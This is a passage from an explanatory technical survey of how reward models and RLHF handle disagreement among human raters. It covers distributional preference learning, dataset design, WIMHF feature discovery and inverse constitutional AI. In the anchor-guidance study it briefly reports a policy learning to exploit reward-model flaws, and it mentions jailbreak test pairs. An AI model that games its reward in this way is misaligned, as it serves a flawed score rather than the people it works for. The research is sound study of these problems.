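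Recovering hidden preferences can take a great deal of data. In a version of the Pell Grant example with five equally common types of people, one type gains 10 units when the grant is mentioned and the other four each lose 1. Unanimous votes correctly favour mentioning the grant, by about 400 to 1, but only about one comparison in 190 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every method of this direct kind must discard all split votes to reach the right policy. For these methods, consistency, meaning convergence to the right answer with unlimited data, therefore conflicts with sample efficiency. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids this conflict, but requires training and storing several models.

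The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF prompts and responses labeled by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. They redrew the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed, which avoided the data loss that would make the method expensive with real people.

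### Data for serving each user

To serve Ana and Ben differently, a developer needs enough labels from each of them. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, calculate a minimum for a model in which each rater has an ideal item and prefers whatever is closer to it. Raters share a sense of which items are similar, which the method also has to learn. With d features and K raters, each rater must answer on average at least

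d + d(d + 1) / (2K)

comparisons. With 10 features, one rater alone would need 65, but 55 raters would need only 11 each, because they share the work of learning what counts as similar. No number of other raters reduces the requirement below d. The calculation also assumes that each answer states exactly how much closer one item is, without error, so ordinary choices between two responses would require more. For a reward model with 4,096 features, d alone is far more than most people would answer, so practical methods have to describe raters with a handful of dimensions.

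Pooling feedback across raters also requires the raters to differ in the right ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies models in which all users share a set of learned features and each user has their own weights. Its diversity condition is that users' weights must together cover every feature direction that could change which response is best for someone, though not the other directions. If detail and warmth can both decide the best answer, but all raters weigh them in the same proportion, their choices reveal only the combination. A large panel of similar people may therefore be less useful than a small, varied one.

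Under Kang's assumptions, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning. When it holds, a system that acts on its current best estimate loses only a limited total amount of reward, however long it runs. Without it, the losses of every method in a broad class grow at least logarithmically over time. A similar result holds for fixed datasets, where the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Kang offers the condition as a way to understand why personalised methods beat ordinary ones in some studies but not others.

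The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users whose labels are tagged with their IDs, so it doesn't by itself cover a new user. It also requires each user's best response to beat the next best by a minimum margin, which is plausible only if the developer treats near-identical paraphrases as a single response. Even then, learning to predict each user's choices doesn't necessarily make the individual features interpretable, as the section on shared reward dimensions explains.

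### Choices in collecting the data

Keeping rater IDs is the easiest of these measures, because the information already exists when the labels arrive. Deciding how to spend a fixed labelling budget is harder. Collecting more labels from each rater helps to estimate that rater's weights, but it leaves money for fewer raters and so gives a poorer picture of the population. A reasonable compromise is to collect several labels from everyone and have some raters repeat some comparisons, ideally after enough time to forget their first answers.

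Raters should also share some prompts. If Ana rates only cooking advice and Ben only tax advice, a difference in their choices may come from the topic. Randomly assigning prompts removes this problem on average. Shared prompts allow a direct comparison, but the same number of ratings then covers fewer topics.

An abstain button is easy to add, but the training method has to handle the abstentions. *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard DPO loss can't represent a tie, because it needs a winner and a loser, and proposes a tie-aware alternative. If the developer wants to know why raters abstain, they also need separate buttons for "These are equally good", "I can't compare these" and "I don't want to answer".

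No labelling scheme helps if the responses barely differ. For instance, raters can't reveal a preference about political outlook when every response has the same outlook. The selection of responses also affects the Borda ranking that ordinary training follows. Shirali and colleagues used data from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much each group of respondents valued each answer option. In 306 of 1,519 questions, the ranking could change if some options appeared in comparisons more often than others.

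Two public datasets keep much of the information that ordinary RLHF data lacks. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024. It contains 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then wrote their own prompts and scored responses from up to four models on a sliding scale. Participants could therefore compare more than two responses, and each score is linked to a person. But each participant had only about five conversations, and people's tastes may be related to the prompts they chose to write.

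Community Alignment, a dataset that Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, has nearly 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose among four responses, and some prompts went to many raters. Before collecting the data, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models. Ordinary sampling therefore produced responses too similar to reveal differences in people's preferences, even on two major dimensions of cultural values. The researchers instead prompted a model to write a set of responses that expressed different values, which made those preferences easier to learn.

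If raters compare deliberately varied responses that the trained policy would rarely produce, the data no longer match the policy's usual output. The worst cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed for standard RLHF relied on this kind of mismatch. Mixing ordinary and deliberately varied responses would be a sensible precaution.

Rater IDs also create a privacy risk. Even a random code links all of one person's choices, which may reveal their politics, religion or health. Combined with age, occupation and country, those choices could identify someone. Measuring persistent disagreement or applying Shirali and colleagues' correction requires only pairs of labels from the same rater, so a developer could give each pair its own code instead of publishing longer histories. Personalisation needs a longer record of each person's choices, and raters should know before they start that the developer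 will keep one.

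## Detecting hidden disagreement without rater labels

Many developers work with comparisons that someone else collected, without rater IDs or repeated labels. They can't infer any one person's preferences from such data, but they may still be able to find the responses that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method for this, distributional preference learning (DPL), in the same paper as their Borda count theorem. It replaces each response's single score with a distribution of possible scores, which should be narrow for an answer that suits nearly everyone and wide for one that some raters love and others hate.

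### From one score to a spread

DPL keeps the standard reward model except for its last layer. In the mean-and-variance version, that layer outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which together define a normal distribution. The model treats a comparison as one random draw from each response's distribution, with the higher draw winning. The predicted chance that A beats B is then

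P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For each comparison that A won, the loss is −ln P(A over B). Wide spreads increase the denominator and pull the prediction towards 50%.

Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap of 1 divided by √4.25 is about 0.49, so the model predicts that A wins about 69% of the time.

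The categorical version drops the assumption that the spread is bell-shaped. It outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores, which in the experiments were ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. If p(i, A) is the probability that A gets the i-th score, the loss when A beats B is

−ln [sum over i and j of p(i, A) × p(j, B) × w(i, j)]

where w(i, j) is 1 if score i is higher than score j, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. The researchers also added a small bonus for spreading the probability over several scores, because it stabilised training. Some of the spread in this version may therefore come from the bonus.

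Wins and losses can reveal a spread because divisive responses sometimes beat much better responses and lose to much worse ones. Response A would beat a response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 about 17% of the time. If A's own standard deviation were 0.5, it would win only 0.2% of the time. A would also lose 17% of its comparisons with a response whose mean was −1, instead of 0.2%. Most responses in a language dataset appear in very few comparisons, so the network has to learn which kinds of answer have such records from similar responses to other prompts. The spread should remain however many comparisons the developer adds, because it doesn't measure how little data the model has seen.

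Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried DPL on an artificial problem in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its face value. From 0.8 upwards, half of the raters value an option at twice its face value and the other half value it at zero, so the average is still the face value. Borda count ranks an option at 0.9 the same as one at 0.4. The standard reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count, while DPL correctly gave widely spread scores to the options above 0.8, where raters disagree.

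For a whole dataset, the paper summarises the spreads in one number:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

The r² value is meant to be the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains, with hidden context accounting for the rest. If A and B were the whole dataset, the variance of the means would be 0.25 and the average of the variances 2.125, so r² would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.125), or about 0.11.

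Developers can also use the spread to rank responses. Ranking by mean puts A first. A cautious developer could instead rank by the 1% quantile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, or about −3.7 for A and −1.2 for B, so the cautious rule picks B. The order switches at roughly the 25% quantile. The data don't determine which quantile to use, so developers have to decide how much weight to give the least satisfied raters.

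### The helpful and harmless experiment

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In their first attempt, a reward model could infer from the prompt which instruction the raters had followed, because most harmful requests were in the harmlessness data and most ordinary ones were in the helpfulness data. They then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and raters. The relabelling made the test cleaner, but it also made the hidden conflict stronger than in the original data.

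The experiment tested several reward models, all fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. One response in each pair was safe and the other unsafe, and a model failed on a pair if it scored the unsafe response higher. A separate test measured how often the models agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Scored unsafe response higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
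|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

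Training on harmlessness alone nearly eliminated the failures, but the resulting model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. On the mixed labels, both DPL models did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by mean. The improvement came entirely from the cautious rule, which cut the categorical model's failures from 60 pairs to 25, compared with 47 for the standard model. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the unsafe article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a wider spread, since the article was both helpful and harmful. The article's low quantile was therefore below the refusal's.

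As expected, r² was also lowest on the mixed labels. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture, while the categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. r² is therefore useful for comparing datasets under the same method, but no fixed value marks a dataset as conflicted, since 0.53 came from mixed labels under one model and from harmlessness labels alone under the other.

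All these results concern reward models ranking text that ChatGPT and Claude had already written. Nobody in the study trained a policy on the cautious scores. Policy training favours any response that scores well, including harmful responses to which the reward model mistakenly gives a narrow spread. A test on 187 existing pairs wouldn't reveal how common those responses are. A developer who knows which instruction each rater followed can more simply train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them explicitly.

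### Whether comparisons can determine the spread

The main objection to DPL is that comparisons don't determine the spreads of the reward distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that a normal-distribution reward model's predictions all stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, or if you multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

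Using the same constant and multiplier for every prompt would do little harm, since neither affects r² or the ranking by quantile. However, raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant and multiplier can differ between prompts without changing any prediction. Different constants change the variance of the means, and therefore r². With different multipliers, a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt may not indicate more disagreement than 0.5 on another, which makes it hard to find a dataset's most divisive prompts.

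With only two responses per prompt, even the cautious ranking is uncertain. The formula adds the two variances, so A would still win 69% of the time if A and B swapped standard deviations. The 1% quantiles would then be −0.2 for A and −4.7 for B, so the cautious rule would pick A. Only what the network has learned from other comparisons can show which response has the wide spread.

DPL also assumes that the two scores in a comparison are drawn independently, even though the same rater judges both responses. Suppose the scores of two long answers each have a standard deviation of 2 because raters disagree about length, and one answer is slightly clearer, which every rater values at 0.2 points. Raters who choose without error would all pick the clearer answer, but DPL with the correct means and standard deviations would predict only a 53% chance of that choice. Fitting the real choices would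 require understating the standard deviations or overstating the gap between the means. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous data isn't enough to determine how score gaps vary between raters, and this is one form of that limit.

Fang and colleagues address this by adding two coarse quality labels, or anchors, for individual responses. One records whether the response is above a low threshold and the other whether it is above a high one, much like sorting responses into bad, normal and good. For example, the thresholds might be −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put response A above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, the lower threshold is one standard deviation below A's mean and the higher one is at the mean. A's mean is therefore 1 and its standard deviation is 2. For B the figures would be 97.7% and 2.3%, which give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.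 The training loss is the comparison loss plus a weighted loss for predicting these labels.

The proof requires the anchor labels to come from the same range of opinions as the comparisons. Existing datasets rarely have such labels, so the experiments derived them from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge, with one score per response. These labels contain no disagreement between people. They may still set the scale, but the spread estimated from them could partly reflect differences between similar texts.

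Anchors improved the reward models in most tests. With Llama-3.2-3B trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 73.2% without anchors and 78.4% to 82.1% with them. But on PPE-P, which measures agreement with human preferences, a standard Bradley-Terry model reached 59.3% and beat two anchored models at 56.3% and 58.2%. With training data from HelpSteer3, the anchored models did better on both benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from the extra knowledge in the anchor labels, which the other models didn't receive.

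Unlike the 2023 study, this one also trained policies. A small Llama policy soon learned to exploit flaws in the reward model without anchors, while policies trained with the anchored versions stayed stable. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score, scoring by a lower quantile gave better results than scoring by a higher one. In both tests, however, the output was judged by a larger reward model that gives each response a single score, so the results can't show whether people with conflicting preferences were better served.

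### When opinions form clusters

A correct mean and standard deviation can still describe a divided population poorly. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of users gain 10 units and 80% lose 1, so the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4. A normal distribution with these values has a 1% quantile of about −9, although nobody loses more than 1. A categorical model could represent both groups and correctly put the quantile at −1, but a cautious rule would still prefer to leave out the grant, because leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Such a rule is useful when the wide spread comes from harm to some users, but it works against a minority whose need causes the spread.

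Such clusters are common in real ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated ratings of the same responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset, on a scale from 0 to 4. About 24% of the responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. A normal distribution has only one peak and can't represent two clusters, so Wang, He and colleagues built a reward model that can produce a distribution of any shape. It refines random noise into a score in steps, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of possible scores.

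The model produced separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses that had both low and high human ratings. But it also did so for 38% of the responses on which raters differed by at most one point, so many of its clusters were false alarms. It had learned from explicit ratings, which contain more information than anonymous comparisons. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved its choice among three responses only from 68.2% to 68.6% for helpfulness and from 62.5% to 62.8% for harmlessness. These gains are far smaller than those in the jailbreak study, where the researchers had deliberately put two conflicting instructions into the data.

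### Weak preferences and divided ones

An even split can mean that raters are deeply divided or that hardly anyone cares. DPL's formula gives 50% whenever the two means are equal, whatever the standard deviations, so an evenly split comparison contains no direct evidence about the spread. It can help to ask raters how much better their choice is to tell these cases apart.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used two datasets that record each rater's judgment. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and could call one significantly better, slightly better or tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a difference of two points or more as significant. They classed a pair as diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was significant. This applied to 39%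 of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with high disagreement, so the researchers had to restore them.

The team read samples of the diverging pairs and categorized the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and ambiguous requests were a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The team concluded that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than mistakes by raters. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and without repeated labels they couldn't tell how much of the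 disagreement came from raters being inconsistent.

Standard reward models largely failed to detect when raters disagreed. One model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings predicted a gap of 1.57 points between the two responses' scores when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 when most called a tie. When raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, the predicted gap was 1.34, close to the gap when they agreed.

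Zhang and colleagues' alternative keeps DPL's mean and variance but predicts the graded labels. It treats a score difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. These fixed cut-offs also fix the scale, because multiplying all the scores by two would now change the predictions. The following made-up pairs both have a mean difference of zero:

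| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak preferences) | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 3 (divided preferences) | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A forced choice would give 50/50 for both. Graded labels are imperfect evidence of preference strength, though. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters may form a weak preference only when a task requires one.

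The researchers measured how often each method rated a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed pair. Guessing would score 0.5. Single-score models, using a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of division, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. DPL's original loss scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but predicted individual choices much less accurately than the standard models. The graded version scored 0.62 and 0.58 without that drop in accuracy. The best result, 0.65 on HelpSteer2, came from a model that predicted the full distribution of ratings. Even that model got about one comparison in three wrong, so these detectors are better suited to choosing examples for people to review than to deciding automatically which ones to discard.

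Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to learn how preference strength varies without graded labels. Their version of DPO multiplies each score gap by a random positive strength and averages the predicted probability over the possible strengths:

loss = −ln [average over b of σ(b × gap)]

where b is the strength, and training learns its distribution together with the policy. If half of the comparisons have a strength of 0.2 and half have 3, a gap of 1 gives a win rate of 75% and a gap of 3 gives only 82%. A single strength that fitted the first figure would predict 96% for the second. Win rates that level off in this way suggest that many choices are weak. However, the gaps are also learned, so with one comparison per prompt a different gap could usually explain the same win rate.

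MixDPO's strength parameter b is always positive, like a reliability number for each rater, so it can weaken a preference but not reverse it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that MixDPO models only strength, not direction. They used HH-RLHF as a control with relatively uniform preferences, and its strengths tended to vary least of the three datasets they studied. Siththaranjan and colleagues had chosen the same dataset because its instructions to raters conflict. So low variation in strength is not evidence that raters agree.

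MixDPO had inconsistent effects on policies. In its best case, on PRISM data, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against a baseline from 51.1% to 62.3%, but the same variant lowered it from 69.3% to 58.2% on HH-RLHF. GPT-4-Turbo chose the winners. When Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed, so these win rates are weak evidence of how well a policy serves people who disagree.

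### Who disagrees, and about what

DPL estimates a separate spread for each response and doesn't track whether the same raters are behind different spreads. Suppose two long answers, one about Paris and one about tax, both have wide spreads. The same half of the raters may like both, in which case a setting for detail would suit them. Or a different half may like each answer, because they care about different topics. The spreads would be identical in both cases. Similarly, a wide spread could flag the answer about the Pell Grant without showing that low-income students are the ones who need it.

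A spread also doesn't explain the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with the widest spreads before releasing a model. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots. They used their best detector to rank the prompts by how divisive five leading models' answers were likely to be, then read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and in 8 the request was ambiguous. The detector only scored the prompts, so the researchers had to work out these explanations themselves.

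## Finding readable preference dimensions in a dataset

The *Diverging Preferences* team read 50 of the prompts their detector had marked as divisive to find out why it had marked them. Reading 100,000 comparisons this way is impractical, and someone who reads a small sample may notice only the differences they already expected, such as length or politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) automates the first pass of reading with a method called WIMHF, which lists the ways a dataset's responses differ, describes each one in a few words of plain English, and estimates how strongly it predicts raters' choices. WIMHF works on pooled comparisons, without rater IDs.

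### From pairs of responses to named features

WIMHF begins with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It uses an OpenAI model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, then subtracts response B's list from response A's. What the responses share largely cancels out, so the result describes how they differ. But no single number in the result stands for a trait such as detail or warmth.

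The next step is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates the difference as

e(A) − e(B) ≈ sum over j of z(j) × d(j)

where e is an embedding, d(j) is a fixed direction that the network has learned for feature j, and z(j) is how far the pair differs in that direction. There are 32 features, but on average only about 4 can have a value other than zero for any one pair. Under this limit, the approximation is good only if the directions match differences that recur across many pairs. A positive z(j) means that A shows more of the feature, and a negative one means that B does. For the two answers about Paris, a feature for background information might have a value of 2, while a feature for emojis would be 0 because neither answer uses any.

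At this point the features have no names. For each one, the researchers took five pairs from the top 5% of its values and asked GPT-5 what distinguished response A from response B. They did this five times with different pairs, which gave five descriptions. To test each description, they gave it to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, along with 300 other pairs on which the feature was active. GPT-5-mini marked each pair +1 if the description fitted A better, −1 if it fitted B better and 0 if it fitted neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers kept the description with the highest fidelity, and dropped the feature if that correlation wasn't statistically significant.

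Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed, and 18 of those were clearly distinct. Replacing the autoencoder's features with the 32 embedding numbers that varied most reduced the average to 12.7. Using principal components, a standard way of summarising data in fewer dimensions, reduced it to 4.9.

However, the test is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average fidelity was 0.33. Three-way marks can't follow a continuous value exactly, so even a perfect description would score below 1. Still, "high-fidelity" in the paper means only that a feature's description works better than chance. Movva and colleagues advise developers to treat the descriptions as a starting point and to read pairs with a range of feature values.

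Researchers also choose how many features the autoencoder has, so the number of distinct features it produces doesn't measure how many dimensions raters care about. On the Community Alignment data, an autoencoder with 32 features produced 24 distinct ones with usable descriptions, and one with 128 produced 72. Larger autoencoders didn't predict raters' choices any better, so the extra features mostly divide the same differences more finely.

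Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature separately, the researchers fitted

P(A over B) = σ(α + β × z + γ × length gap)

where z is the feature's value on a standardised scale, the length gap is A's word count minus B's on a similar scale, and the fit determines α, β and γ. If β is 0.5, raising z from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds that A wins by 1.65, which turns an even chance into 62%. The paper mostly reports a simpler figure, the difference in predicted win rate between responses that show more of the feature than their rival and responses that show less. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, an effect of −31 percentage points means that the one with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time.

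The length term is needed because raters often prefer longer responses, so without it any feature typical of long responses would look popular. But it makes features about length hard to interpret. In the Reddit data, concise and direct advice raised the win rate by 31 points, long explanations or personal anecdotes raised it by 29, and detailed multi-sentence responses lowered it by 10. Each description is easy to read, but a developer couldn't tell from them whether Reddit users like detail.

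### Measurable and expressed preferences

Since the autoencoder never sees the labels, WIMHF can separate raters' choices from the differences between responses. A dataset's measurable preferences are the features on which its paired responses differ, and its expressed preferences are the features that predict which response raters chose. Raters can express a preference on a feature only if the responses differ on it.

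The preference dimensions in a dataset depend heavily on its responses, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both projects told raters to start conversations about values. In PRISM, whose responses came from many models, the features that WIMHF found mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied responses, the features concern content, such as whether a response recommends luxury or budget options, or whether it gives practical steps or advice on mindset. A developer can check which features the responses vary on before paying for any labels, and generate new responses if an important dimension is missing.

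Some measurable features have no average effect on which response raters choose. In 14% of Community Alignment pairs, one response recommended minimalist, budget-friendly options more than the other did, and this difference had zero effect on the win rate. One β for the whole dataset can't show whether raters didn't care or their opposite tastes cancelled out.

Because Community Alignment has rater IDs, Movva and colleagues could also let β vary from rater to rater. They assumed that each feature's β was normally distributed across raters and estimated the mean and standard deviation. By far the most divisive feature was the use of prose paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Unlike a distributional reward model, this method can identify what raters disagree about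 and estimate the size of the minority.

### Checks against choices, explanations and experts

The researchers tested how much of raters' behaviour the features capture by predicting each choice from all of the pair's feature values together. They compared these predictions with those of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a predictor gives response A a higher win probability in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for about four active features per pair. The researchers had first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, on which the features would probably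 do worse.

Some Community Alignment raters also wrote down why they had chosen a response. WIMHF never uses these explanations, so they offer a separate check. GPT-5 read 5,000 of them and judged whether each one mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% when it was given four random inactive features, so some features are general enough to match many explanations by chance. GPT-5 was also told to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a list and a rater who complained about one would both count as matching a feature about lists.

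Wu's experiment with swapped responses is another reason for caution, because participants often explained the merits of a response they had rejected. The match rate is therefore good evidence that the features describe things raters notice, but weaker evidence that raters chose based on those things.

Three machine learning researchers from outside the team also judged the descriptions of 47 features that predicted choices. By median score, all 47 descriptions were clear, and 41 would help someone understand the raters. These scores concern only the wording, so a clear description may still poorly describe when its feature is active.

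### Conflicts between datasets

Developers often train one model on a mix of several feedback datasets. WIMHF's results suggest that this can combine opposite preferences. The effects below are percentage-point changes in win rate, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
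| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |

LMArena is a public website where visitors give two chatbots the same prompt and vote for the better answer. The researchers read the pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and found that one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Visitors nearly always preferred the unsafe content, whereas the HH-RLHF labels favour refusals in such cases.

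Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so similar descriptions in the table may not refer to exactly the same feature. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers wrote 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini judge them on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. The conflicts between datasets remained. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment raters disliked them. LMArena users favored an informal tone, which was the feature PRISM raters disliked most.

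Differences between these datasets can come from how the preferences were collected, as well as from people's tastes. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on forum comments, where readers may want jokes. HH-RLHF raters followed instructions, and for part of the data they had to pick the more harmful response, so the other one counted as preferred. On LMArena, people vote on refusals of their own requests. The same person could easily mark an answer as harmful when working as a paid rater and vote for a similar one when visiting LMArena.

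In the terms of the first section, the source of a comparison becomes hidden context once a developer pools the datasets. Unlike a rater's mood or income, it costs nothing to recover, because the developer knows which dataset each comparison came from. They can give the reward model that information, train separate models, or leave out labels that they don't want to follow. (Movva and colleagues tried reversing some of the LMArena labels, with results that the section on robustness covers.)

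The −31 figure may cover more than explicit refusals. The refusal feature was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model that searched the dataset for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. If that count is about right, nearly half of the pairs used for the figure contain something milder, such as a hedged or partial answer.

### Sustainability in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. This probably doesn't mean that the raters were hostile or indifferent to the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

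The pairs themselves suggest a different explanation. Movva and colleagues conclude that raters probably rejected the responses about sustainability because it had nothing to do with the request. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response recommended a black tuxedo with a white shirt, while the losing one told the user to put sustainability first and to rent or buy second-hand. Another user wanted help building a first website and received advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. The way the team generated the responses may have contributed, since a model that has to express diverse values will sometimes include one that is irrelevant to the request.

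A made-up example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose raters have no view on sustainability. Of the responses that emphasise it, 80% are off-topic and win only 15% of their comparisons, while the other 20% are on-topic and win half. Overall, responses that emphasise sustainability win 22% of their comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to give lower scores to any response that emphasises sustainability, even when a user asks how to cut their home's emissions.

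WIMHF is prone to this kind of mistake because it fits a separate regression for each feature and controls only for length, so a feature's estimated effect also reflects anything else that tends to come with it. An easy first check would be to control for direct, practical answers, a feature that raised the win rate by 36 points in the same dataset, and see how much of the sustainability effect remains. A better check would be to collect comparisons on prompts where sustainability is relevant, using pairs of responses that differ in little else.

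Relevance may not fully explain the effect, which varied significantly with raters' country and political views, as it might if some raters disliked the topic itself. Across raters, the effect had a mean β of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If those values follow a normal distribution, about 10% of raters favoured sustainability even in these pairs.

A similar problem appears in HH-RLHF, where responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. The raters may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a reward model could still learn to penalise every admission of uncertainty, including honest ones.

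### Principles proposed by a language model

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI; Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead infers a constitution from existing judgements. A language model reads the comparisons and proposes reasons for the choices. The goal is to find the list of at most n principles that would lead a language model to agree with as many of the original choices as possible.

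The algorithm first shows the language model one comparison at a time, including which response won, and asks for principles that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, picking the first response, the second or neither. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons or are wrong more often than right, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect picks, and returns the top n.

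This was tested on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons with four human labels each. Constitutions were derived from 65 comparisons and tested on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the human majority about as often with a constitution as without one. High agreement in this case doesn't show that the constitution explains anything, because GPT-4o's choices were already much the same without it.

A more telling test reversed all the labels, so that the worse response always counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one, so the principles had captured something about the data. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. The test therefore measures a constitution together with the model that applies it, and a correct principle can fail because the model doesn't follow it.

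Like WIMHF, ICAI explains the data, not any reward model trained on them. It covers only expressed preferences, so it would not show a developer that the responses never varied in some important way. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that a constitution is a "lossy", non-unique compression, so a quite different list might fit the same choices equally well.

In a later critique of the approach, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including Findeis, argue that a flat list of principles isn't enough to determine a decision. If a constitution tells the model to prefer both informative answers and direct ones, these principles conflict for the two answers about Paris. The list gives no weights, so the language model has to supply its own. A single explanation per comparison also misses much of the nuance, so *Democratic ICAI*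 has several AI personas debate each choice, then extracts the principles from their arguments.

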